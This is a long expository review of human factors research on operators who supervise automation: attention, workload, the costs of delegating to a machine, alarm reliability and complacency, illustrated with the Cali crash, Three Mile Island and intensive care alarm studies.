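# Cognitive overload and diverted attention in people who work with automated systems

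## What the operator still does after automation

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people used to do, seldom removes people altogether. Someone still tells the machine what to do, checks that it does it and takes over when it fails. This work takes attention and sometimes requires skills that the person never needed before. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have examined this problem in cockpits, control rooms and cars, and more recently in offices where software carries out long tasks with little help. They want to know when a machine takes up more attention than it frees, and whether the person still improves the result when that happens.

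The operator of an automated system (the person who uses, directs or watches it) still has to set goals, watch, judge and step in. An airline pilot cruising on autopilot does all of these. The autopilot moves the control surfaces and holds altitude, heading and speed, but the pilot enters the route into the flight computer before departure. When air traffic control clears the aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot dials it in and reads the display to confirm the change. Between such tasks, the pilot watches the fuel, the weather, the engines and the autopilot. The pilot also decides whether to fly round any thunderstorms ahead, and flies by hand if the autopilot disconnects. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the jobs left to the operator are often those that designers did not know how to automate.

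Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe it as a person intermittently giving commands to a computer and receiving feedback from it, while the computer is connected to the process under control. The computer runs a fast loop, reading sensors and moving actuators many times a second, and the person runs a slow loop around it. The operator is free between interventions but does not always choose when the next one comes.

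The operator's main task is the job they are there to do, as distinct from handling the machine. A pilot's main task is to get the aircraft safely to its destination. Typing waypoints into the flight computer serves that task, but a pilot who is typing is not looking out of the window. Attention diversion here means that handling the machine takes attention the main task needs at that moment, as happens when another aircraft appears while the pilot is typing.

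To step in, the operator also has to know what is going on. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard account of this knowledge, called situation awareness, in 1995. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* describes three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A pilot who notices that the fuel reading is lower than planned has reached the first level. Working out that a headwind is the cause takes the second, and realising that the aircraft will land without its reserve takes the third. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next, as when a pilot reads every gauge correctly but doesn't understand the situation. Endsley's own method of measuring situation awareness is to question people during a simulated task. Cummings and colleagues report concerns that the questions may disrupt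 the work, or that people who expect them may start to watch different things.

### Levels and stages of automation

How much work remains for the operator depends on the system's design. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator still has to do |
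|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose one and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose one and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accept or reject it, then act |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless the operator objects | Object in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report and correct errors afterwards |
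| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Remember to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | Respond to whatever reports arrive |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

A distracted operator causes a delay at level 5, which military writers call management by consent, because the computer waits for approval before it acts. At level 6, management by exception, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it in time, so a distracted operator lets the computer's mistake go through.

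A single number describes most systems only crudely, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the airliner, weather radar gathers information with little help and the autopilot carries out the turn, but the pilot still decides whether to divert. Much of the later research rests on another point in the paper, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

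More automation generally reduces workload in routine operation, according to Cummings and colleagues, but their account of two displays for missile planners shows a drawback. One display gave the planners detailed data on missiles and missions with only simple filtering (level 2). The other presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices (level 3). In preliminary results, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display took too much work to use, but they also felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. The graphical display saved the planners effort partly by removing information they would need to judge the computer's proposals.

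Neither the scale nor the four stages should be relied on too heavily to predict how operators will behave. In an exchange with Kaber, a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex working systems, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. The levels are still a convenient way to describe what a design leaves to the person, but how well the person does that work depends heavily on attention.

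### Why two visual tasks collide

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks use. Longo, Wickens and colleagues acknowledge in *Human Mental Workload* (2022) that researchers do not fully agree on how to characterise it. Nearly all assume that capacity is limited, but they have differed more over what that capacity consists of. Some early theories treated attention as a single channel that handles one thing at a time. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman proposed that it was more like a common pool of effort, from which each task draws as much as it needs.

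Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), recounts why he came to think that there must be several pools. He had compared more than 50 studies in which people did two tasks at once. In some of them, making one task harder did no harm to the other. That is difficult to explain if both tasks draw on one pool that is already in full use. The pairs that went well together tended to use different mental processes, and Wickens eventually sorted the differences into four dimensions:

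- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code:** spatial material uses different resources from verbal material.
- **Modality:** hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- **Visual channel:** focal vision, which reads text and recognises objects, uses different resources from ambient vision, which senses movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

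Two tasks interfere more when they fall on the same side of more of these divisions. Wickens scores this interference from 0 to 8. Each task adds 0 points if the person can do it automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for each division in which both tasks fall on the same side.

Suppose a driver on a busy, winding road (2 points) gets a short message from the car (1 point). If the message appears as text on the dashboard, reading it and looking out for hazards are both perceptual, visual and focal, so the overlap adds 3 points and the total is 6. If the car speaks the message, the two tasks share only the perceptual stage and the total falls to 4. The code adds no points in either case, since the road is spatial and the message verbal. Some conflict remains with speech, because listening and looking still compete for some perceptual capacity,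 and a driver listening to one voice will struggle to follow another.

Horrey and Wickens tested a version of the formula in a driving simulator. They combined three levels of road difficulty with a second task presented by sound, on a display in the driver's forward view, or on a lower display. Across the nine combinations, the formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the second task impaired drivers' responses to unexpected hazards, and 92 percent in how much performance on the second task suffered. It predicted lane keeping poorly. Wickens attributes this to the formula's omission of ambient vision, which lets a driver hold the lane while glancing down, and to the fact that drivers gave lane keeping priority over other things. Both explanations are plausible, though he offers them after the fact. The high percentages also describe differences among only nine conditions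 in one simulator. Wickens recommends the model for comparing designs, but warns that it cannot be used to determine whether performance will be acceptable.

### Overload and underload

A person whose tasks take less than their full mental capacity has some left for surprises. Cognitive overload occurs when the tasks need more capacity than the person has, and performance falls. Human factors researchers call the boundary the red line. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were well past it in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and hundreds of alarms and warnings reached them within a very short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, they coped by concentrating on a few explanations, all wrong, and ignoring some of the evidence that did not fit.

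Nobody knows how to set the red line for overload in advance for a given person and job. Young, Brookhuis and colleagues (2015) list this among the field's open challenges in *State Of Science*, and Wickens notes that researchers have no single scale of demand to mark it on. Researchers often identify overload by the drop in performance it is supposed to explain, which makes some claims about overload hard to test.

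Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that underload can damage performance at least as much as overload, and propose that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low. If so, a driver whose car has been steering itself for an hour has less capacity when the steering fails than a driver who was steering all along. This idea fits their early simulator results in *Automotive automation* (1997), where automation lowered drivers' workload and a significant proportion of them could not effectively take back control when it failed. But a failed takeover alone doesn't show that capacity shrank. Drivers with unchanged capacity could also fail because they had stopped watching the road, or were checking the system less often than its failure rate warranted (complacency).

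Textbooks often draw performance against workload as an inverted U, with performance best at a moderate workload and worse under overload or underload. They call this the Yerkes-Dodson law. The curve is a useful picture, but the original experiment did not study workload.

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they received an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it made no mistakes for three consecutive days. They varied the strength of the shock and the difference in brightness between the boxes. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with the strongest shock, 420 units on the experimenters' scale. At medium difficulty, the best of three strengths was about 300 units. When the boxes were hard to tell apart,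 the best was 195, though only two mice were tested at each strength in that condition. Learning speed therefore followed an inverted U for the harder discriminations, and its peak moved to weaker shocks as difficulty increased.

*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) traces the single curve to psychologists of the 1950s, including Donald Hebb, who asserted without citing the mouse experiments that performance always peaks at moderate arousal. Later writers named Hebb's curve after Yerkes and Dodson. The horizontal axis has changed twice, from shock strength to arousal and then to workload. *From law to folklore*, a study of how the law entered management textbooks, finds the evidence for it inadequate. The claim that both too little and too much workload harm operators therefore needs support from research with operators.

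### How researchers measure workload

The most familiar measure of workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also compare the scales in fifteen pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each rating then counts in proportion to how often the person picked its scale. The questionnaire costs little and can be used almost anywhere. However, people judge the whole period at once, from memory, so the score may barely reflect twenty frantic seconds in a quiet hour.

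Researchers can add a second task, such as answering a tone or comparing two shapes, and measure how well people do it alongside the main one. Good performance on the second task implies spare capacity. The driving-simulator experiment in *Malleable attentional resources theory* used this method at four levels of vehicle automation and found that workload fell clearly at some of them. But if attention comes in several pools, the second task can detect spare capacity only in the pools it uses, so a driver with no visual attention to spare may still answer tones perfectly.

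Researchers can record physiological signs, such as heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain, continuously and without asking the person anything. But the signals are noisy and differ greatly between people, which Cummings and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to using them to switch automation on and off. Charles and Nixon (2019), in *Measuring mental workload using physiological measures*, reviewed six such measures and concluded that no single one clearly distinguishes levels of workload.

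Wickens observes that questionnaires and physiological signs also generally do not show which resources a task is using. A workload score does not show whether a person was attending to the right thing, either. The pilot who typed waypoints while another aircraft approached may have had plenty of spare capacity, and in that case would truthfully have reported an easy flight.

### Two ways a machine can reduce what the person contributes

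The value added by the human is how much the person's involvement improves the overall result, minus any loss it causes in the main task. A machine can lower this value by requiring skills the person lacks. A pilot who flies very well by hand may be poor at programming a flight computer, or at working out from its displays why the aircraft has begun to climb. The operator is then attentive but contributes little, and may make matters worse by changing something that was right.

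An automated system can also lower an operator's performance by taking attention that the main task needs, even when the operator is expert at using the system. This can happen with or without overload, because people do not always direct their attention where it would do the most good. Wickens lists several ways attention is misdirected outside the laboratory: interruptions divert it, sounds capture it, and people fixate on one thing and neglect everything else.

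Lack of skill and loss of attention often occur together. In Wickens's scoring, a task scores 0 for a practised person who does it automatically and 2 for someone who finds it difficult, so a beginner gives up more attention to get the same work out of the machine. Practice can reduce the attention a task needs, but a pilot still cannot read a screen and search the sky at the same instant. If the search mattered more, the pilot's involvement with the machine can do more harm than good, even when every entry was correct.

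## Operating the machine as a second task

A pilot who wants the flight computer to do a job must first program it, which is a task in itself. Suppose a controller changes an airliner's route twenty minutes before landing. The pilot can turn a knob to set each new heading on the autopilot, or type the new route into the flight computer and let it handle all the turns. Typing may save effort over the whole route, but the pilot has to do it during the descent.

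### The cost of each step

Deciding whether to delegate already takes some thought. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) predicts that people's use of an automated aid depends partly on how its reliability compares with that of manual work. Even a perfect machine, however, may take too long to instruct. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) gives the example of multiplying 28 by 34. A computer does this millions of times faster than a person, but anyone who has to write the program first would do better with pencil and paper.

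Giving the instruction means switching tasks, and the switch itself slows people slightly. In 1995 the psychologists Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had volunteers alternate between judging letters and judging digits. The volunteers were a few tenths of a second slower just after each switch, and some of the delay remained even when they knew the switch was coming and had more than a second to prepare. A pilot can tolerate a delay that short, but the typing that follows is more dangerous because the aircraft may do something unexpected in the meantime. The magazine AeroSafety World (2010) describes pilots who reprogram the flight computer just as the aircraft levels off, fail to notice that the autopilot has changed modes, and stray from their altitude.

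A fully automated task becomes an extra monitoring task that the operator is obliged to do, according to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014). The operator has to remember that the machine is working, and a light or a sound can be a reminder to look. Bainbridge and Dorneich, in *Processes Underlying Human Performance*, point out that very noticeable signals attract attention whether or not they matter, so the reminder can also interrupt the operator's thinking about the main task.

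Checking means comparing what the machine did with what the operator wanted. The pilot compares the route on the display with the controller's instructions and the chart, and has to remember or look up both. If the route is wrong, the pilot either corrects the entry or stops using the computer and flies the turns by hand, with less time left than at the start. For people who review code written by an AI system, checking may be the longest step.

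Finally, the operator has to find their place in the main task again. In 2014 the psychologists Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zach Hambrick had people work through a fixed sequence of steps and occasionally interrupted them to type a few letters. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. Altmann and Trafton's explanation is that a suspended goal fades from memory while a person works on something else. In 2008 Christopher Monk, Trafton and Deborah Boehm-Davis found that longer or more demanding interruptions also make people slower to resume.

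These were simple laboratory tasks that paused until the volunteers came back, so the figures don't apply directly to a cockpit. Returning is harder in one respect when the main task has continued in the meantime, because the pilot has to work out what has changed as well as remember what they were doing. An airliner at 240 knots, for example, covers a nautical mile during fifteen seconds of typing.

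### When delegation saves time

Delegation saves the operator time only if all these steps together take less time than doing the job by hand:

instruction + reorientation + checking + (failure rate × repair time) < time by hand

In a hypothetical example, a job takes 60 seconds by hand. Delegating it takes 40 seconds: 15 to instruct the machine, 10 to get back into the main task and 15 to check the result. Whenever the machine fails, the operator spends another 60 seconds redoing the job by hand. If the machine fails 20 percent of the time, this adds an average of 12 seconds per job, for a total of 52, so delegation saves 8 seconds. At a 40 percent failure rate, it adds 24 seconds, for a total of 64, which is slower than doing the job by hand. The two methods take the same average time when the machine fails one time in three.

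The sum includes only the seconds that need the operator's attention. It leaves out the wait, which is reasonable only if the operator can use that time for something else. It is also accurate only if the check catches every failure. An operator who skipped the check would spend only 25 seconds, but would leave the 20 percent of jobs that fail uncorrected.

Short jobs are poor candidates for delegation. With the same overheads, a job that takes 30 seconds by hand would never be worth delegating, even to a machine that never failed. Repeated jobs are better candidates, because one instruction can cover a lot of work. For example, an aircraft may follow a route for hours after the pilot enters it at the gate.

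Delegation can be faster on average and still miss a deadline. At the 20 percent failure rate, it takes 40 seconds four times out of five and 100 seconds one time in five. An operator with plenty of time should still delegate. An operator who must finish within 70 seconds should do the job by hand, because that always takes 60 seconds, while delegation has a 20 percent chance of missing the deadline.

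### Clumsy automation

A machine can reduce an operator's total work and still cause overload if it adds work when the operator is already busy. Suppose a flight computer removes 30 minutes of work from a long cruise but adds 2 minutes of work to the last 10 minutes before landing. The pilot's total work falls by 28 minutes. But if those last 10 minutes already contained 9 minutes of work, the pilot now has 11 minutes of work to do in 10.

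The psychologist Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for this pattern, in which the machine reduces workload when it is already light and adds to it when it is already heavy. *Clumsy Use of Technology*, by Woods, Dekker and colleagues, credits him with the term and gives pilots' dealings with flight computers as an example. Wiener spent three years studying crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with computer-driven displays. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload, according to his *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989). His *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* lists among its findings that workload might go up or down, and that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports.

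Near an airport, aircraft are closest together and controllers change the plan most often. A pilot steering by hand or with a knob can follow a new instruction almost at once, but one relying on a programmed route may have to rewrite it, wasting the work that went into the old one. A pilot directing a drone from a tablet in the cockpit can face the same problem under fire.

Pilots could use the quiet hours to prepare for the busy minutes, and some do. But in *What Were They Thinking*, Werfelman (2014) reports on a study that found pilots may not spend all the time that automation frees thinking about the flight. Preparation also helps only with changes that the pilot can foresee.

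The pattern also appears outside aviation. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* describes how staff in heart surgery operating rooms adapted to a new computer system. They changed the system's setup and the way they did their own jobs to fit it into the operation. Such adjustments can make a clumsy machine tolerable, but the staff have to work them out for themselves.

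### Why a skilled operator may leave an aid unused

Kirlik's 1993 article, which grew out of his 1991 report, explains why a skilled operator may be right not to use an aid when busy, even though designers may assume that operators will.

The problem appeared in a laboratory simulation in which volunteers piloted a scout helicopter over a forest for 30 minutes at a time, looking for cargo and enemy craft. Five worked alone and also had to direct four other helicopters by typing commands. The experimenters expected these five to fly by hand, which was faster and used less fuel, and to switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type. None of them did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both methods but were no more likely to use the autopilot when typing than at other times.

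The reason was probably the set-up time. Programming and engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and a delay could mean losing one of the other helicopters for the rest of the mission.

Kirlik modelled the choice as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a system that moves between states and earns rewards at a rate that depends on its state and the operator's actions. The four states were flying by hand or on autopilot, with or without a command to type. On average, typing took 10 seconds and 40 seconds passed before the next command. Each second on autopilot earned one point. He then calculated the best policy for different set-up times, levels of piloting skill and penalties for delaying a command.

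Suppose a pilot earns 1.4 points a second when flying by hand, and there is no penalty for delaying a command. Without the autopilot, the pilot earns points for 40 of every 50 seconds and none while typing, for an average of about 1.1 points a second. If the autopilot takes one second to set up and the pilot engages it for each typing session, points keep accumulating during the typing and the average rises to about 1.3. Once set-up takes more than seven seconds, the gain disappears and the best policy is to fly by hand throughout.

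Penalties for delay make switching even less attractive. When the penalty for a second of delay was five times the reward for a second of autopilot flight, switching was the best policy only if set-up took a second or less. With a longer set-up, the pilot did best to use one method throughout, as three of the volunteers had done. The two who mixed methods may also have had a good reason, since they seemed to fly by hand when they needed to steer precisely to a target they could not mark accurately on the autopilot's map.

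Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, and there were only five volunteers. The model describes what a well-adapted operator would do, but it does not show that the volunteers reasoned this way. It still makes a useful prediction for designers. In the example above, cutting the set-up time from seven seconds to one raises the result by more than a tenth, even though the autopilot flies no better.

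### American Airlines flight 965

Kirlik's volunteers could safely turn away from their helicopter because it coasted to a stop at the same altitude, but a descending airliner keeps losing altitude while its pilots are looking away.

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was approaching Cali, Colombia, along a narrow mountain valley. It had left about two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time, apparently to protect the flight attendants' rest period. Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, used the flight recorders and the flight computer's memory to reconstruct what followed in its official inquiry, the *Cali Accident Report* (1996).

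The crew had programmed an approach to runway 01, from the far side of the airport. At 21:36 the controller offered them runway 19, which lay straight ahead. They accepted after a four-second exchange in which the first officer said, "we'll have to scramble to get down." They then had to find and study a new chart, enter and verify the new approach, recalculate speeds and altitudes, and descend faster, while also watching the aircraft's course and talking to the controller.

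A minute earlier, the captain had told the computer to fly directly to the Cali radio beacon, and the software had deleted every point in between. This removed Tulua, the beacon where the new approach began, from the pilots' display. The aircraft passed Tulua without either pilot realising it.

One of the pilots then tried to set a course for Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The chart identified Rozo by the letter R, but the database stored it only under its full name. The pilot typed R, as on the chart, and took the first beacon on the list, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, about 130 miles away. In simulator tests after the accident, before the pilot confirmed the course, typing R drew a dashed line that ran off the edge of the map to the east-north-east. The airline required its pilots to verify such a change and get the other pilot's approval, but this crew did neither. The aircraft turned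 left towards the mountains and flew east for about a minute, still descending.

The first officer asked where they were, and the captain did not know. They turned back to the right to line up with the runway again, but a ridge was now in the way. The captain was still trying to find Tulua on the computer, although it was behind them. At 21:41:15 the ground proximity warning sounded. The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but the aircraft hit the ridge about thirteen seconds later, at roughly 8,900 feet. Four of the 163 people on board survived.

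Aeronautica Civil found that, for more than a minute before the crash, nobody was monitoring the flight path. It concluded that the captain's attention had narrowed, under stress, to repeated attempts to find Tulua through the computer. One of the four probable causes it named was the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing and took too much work. About a minute before the crash, the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and the top of the ridge was at about 9,000. A pilot who had noticed the descent and levelled off then would probably have cleared the ridge, even on the wrong course.

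Attention to the computer was only part of the cause. The pilots accepted an approach they had too little time to prepare for, and they continued after several signs that they should abandon it. They did not know that the letter R meant different things on the chart and in the computer, and closer attention might not have taught them this. The software had removed the points they needed. When they tried to climb, they did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels they had raised to descend faster. Retracting them one second into the climb could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of first impact. It was also dark, the chart did not depict the mountains graphically, and the controller had no radar.

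The inquiry concluded that the crew's errors caused the accident in combination and that no single error would have caused it alone, so nobody can say how much the programming contributed. But the accident is harder to dismiss as a freak event because a similar one happened in 1992, when a Thai Airways Airbus hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were working with the flight computer. American had covered the Kathmandu crash in training for more than 95 percent of its pilots, probably including the two who flew to Cali.

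### The evidence that automation lowers total load

Flight computers have nevertheless removed a great deal of work from the cockpit. Large airliners used to carry a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Olson notes in *Identifying and Mitigating Risks* that automated navigation and control allowed airlines to do without the navigator and the engineer. Two people could hardly have taken over the work of four if the computers had only replaced old tasks with new ones. But a smaller crew has fewer people to share a sudden burst of work. At Cali both pilots were trying to work out their position, and there was no third crew member to watch the altitude.

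Most evidence from pilots is also favourable. In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed pilots who flew the Boeing 757 and 767 for a large American airline, and received 562 usable replies, which they reported in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the pilots gave an average of 3.79 to the statement that automation frees them to manage the flight, and 2.69 to the statement that automation does not reduce workload because there is more to monitor. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft tended to be more positive. These are opinions, though informed by working with the equipment, and only about a fifth of the pilots who received the survey returned it.

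In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people controlled a simulated process with different tasks automated. Under normal conditions, they performed best when the machine carried out the actions, but this made it harder for them to recover after a failure. A NASA presentation proposes a general rule that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the evidence for such a rule weak in complex work, and tested it with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. They argued that their results contradicted the rule, but its defenders replied that the simulation's design limited the conclusions anyone could draw.

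In the same survey, Hutchins and colleagues asked whether pilots sometimes spend more time setting up and managing the automation than they would spend flying by hand. The average answer was close to neutral, at 3.17, because the pilots were split between agreeing and disagreeing. More of them leaned towards agreement than in Wiener's survey a decade earlier, even though they had more experience with automated aircraft and liked the automation better overall. The difference may come from the two airlines' policies, or from more crowded skies that required pilots to reprogram the computer in flight more often.

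## Watching for failures and answering alarms

After a pilot programs the flight computer, someone still has to notice if it goes wrong. Nurses using heart monitors and drivers whose cars steer themselves face the same problem. They can watch the machine, which takes attention from the main task, or look only when an alarm sounds. Most people do some of both, and the balance depends partly on which mistakes they expect the alarm to make.

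An alarm can fail by staying silent when something is wrong (a miss) or by sounding when nothing is (a false alarm). Designers can reduce one error by moving the alarm's threshold, but this increases the other. A heart monitor set to sound at 120 beats a minute misses fewer emergencies than one set to 150, but it also sounds for more patients who have only sat up in bed. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) observe that designers generally choose a low threshold, which produces many more false alarms than misses.

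When faults are rare, even an accurate alarm system will usually give more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a fault is present in one minute out of every 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 99 percent of the minutes with a fault and 1 percent of those without one. In 100,000 minutes, it will sound 99 times when there is a fault and 999 times when there is not. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so an operator who assumes an alarm is false will usually be right.

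### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Reliance is how the operator behaves while the alarm is silent. A fully reliant operator never looks at the gauges and gives all their attention to other work. Compliance is how the operator responds when the alarm sounds, and a fully compliant one stops all other work and acts. Meyer's account suggests that missed faults reduce reliance, because the operator has to keep looking for faults the alarm did not report. False alarms reduce compliance, because the operator learns that often there is no fault when the alarm sounds.

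Wickens and colleagues tested this by recording where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone. The pilots' main task was to steer to a series of targets and inspect them through a camera. They also searched the ground for small camouflaged objects and watched a set of gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were 60 percent reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect.

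| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges, in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged objects found, in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| System failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm missed failures spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots who had no alarm. They also found fewer objects on the ground, though that difference was only marginally significant. When their alarm sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots who had more false alarms took about four times as long to look, and the researchers estimate that these pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds checking whether the alert was real.

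When the pilots were busy, both groups with unreliable alarms detected far fewer failures than the group with no alarm. All the groups flew the drone to its targets about equally well, so the pilots protected their main task and the alarms' errors harmed their other work.

Each pilot encountered only a few errors, which made the results imprecise. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore gave 32 students many more errors. In 80 trials of 30 seconds, the students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Half the trials contained a failure. One unreliable aid signalled all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

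Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. The students whose aid missed failures answered a real alert in about 0.4 seconds, as did those with a perfect aid, while those used to false alarms took 1.7 seconds. But false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. The students whose aid gave false alarms had no reason to look at the gauge while the aid was silent, since it never missed a failure. Yet even before any alert had sounded, they tracked clearly worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway.

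One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people may conclude that the aid is bad in general without considering which errors it makes. Another is that the students may have been looking at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, although they ended up slower. In either case, the harm from a false alarm goes beyond the few seconds needed to dismiss it.

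An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon estimated that such an aid stops being useful below about 70 percent reliability. This figure is only a rough guide, because the review combined studies with different tasks and mixtures of errors. An unreliable alarm may still help someone who can check it at a glance.

### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospital staff use the term "alarm fatigue" when people respond less to alarms after hearing many false or unimportant ones. In 2013 the nursing researcher Barbara Drew and her colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco, and counted more than 2.5 million in 31 days. Most appeared only on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would have heard one from their beds about every four minutes, in addition to those from neighbouring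 beds. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent of them false.

An alarm can also be correct but need no response, as when a patient's oxygen level dips briefly and recovers. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care, and 99 percent of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard from a patient in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This fits the laboratory results on compliance, but the study was observational, and the nurses may have had good reasons for waiting. They knew their patients, and if a loose sensor had repeatedly set off a patient's alarm, it was probably the cause the next time too.

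The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and in 80 of them the patient died. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. The figures cover more than alarm fatigue, because the causes also included alarms that staff had switched off, set wrongly or could not hear.

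### The alarm flood at Three Mile Island

Most of the alarms that overwhelmed the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 signaled real, nontrivial problems. One stuck valve had disrupted much of the plant, and each affected part set off its own alarms. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that the operators could not suppress the unimportant alarms. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

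None of these alarms directly indicated that the relief valve was open. A light on the control panel had gone out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cummings and colleagues add that no instrument showed the level of cooling water in the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. That reading was high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while the core was losing water through the valve. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak.

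The operators needed fewer messages about consequences and one reliable message about the cause. Better compliance with the alarms would not have solved the problem, because nobody can respond to hundreds of alarms at once, and the operators lacked the diagnosis they needed to decide which ones mattered. Raising the thresholds would not have helped much, since the readings really were abnormal.

### The complacency experiment

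Operators have little reason to watch a machine that works well most of the time, so a failure without an alarm may go unnoticed. Aviation investigators had blamed accidents on complacency for years before Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested the idea properly in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report for the US Navy. The report was part of a programme on adaptive automation, which takes over or hands back tasks as the operator's workload changes.

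Twenty-four adults did three tasks on one screen in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a fault moved a gauge's pointer away from the middle. When the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

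The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 percent) for some participants and 9 (56.25 percent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four sessions of three blocks. In the last two blocks, the computer caught no faults.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the participants whose computer alternated between the two rates caught significantly more of the faults it missed in every block. Their detection rate rose above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low, averaging about a third. When the computer failed completely after 100 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up. Both groups had detected faults equally well during training, when they watched the gauges without the computer.

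Participants whose computer missed seven faults in every block were not significantly more watchful than those whose computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an impression of a machine when they first use it, and that the impression hardens if the machine keeps behaving the same way.

The published version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), added a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 people. The new participants supervised only the gauges, and they detected the computer's failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or variable. The faults were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them only when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel pumps, just as people in a cockpit or a control room usually have other duties to attend to.

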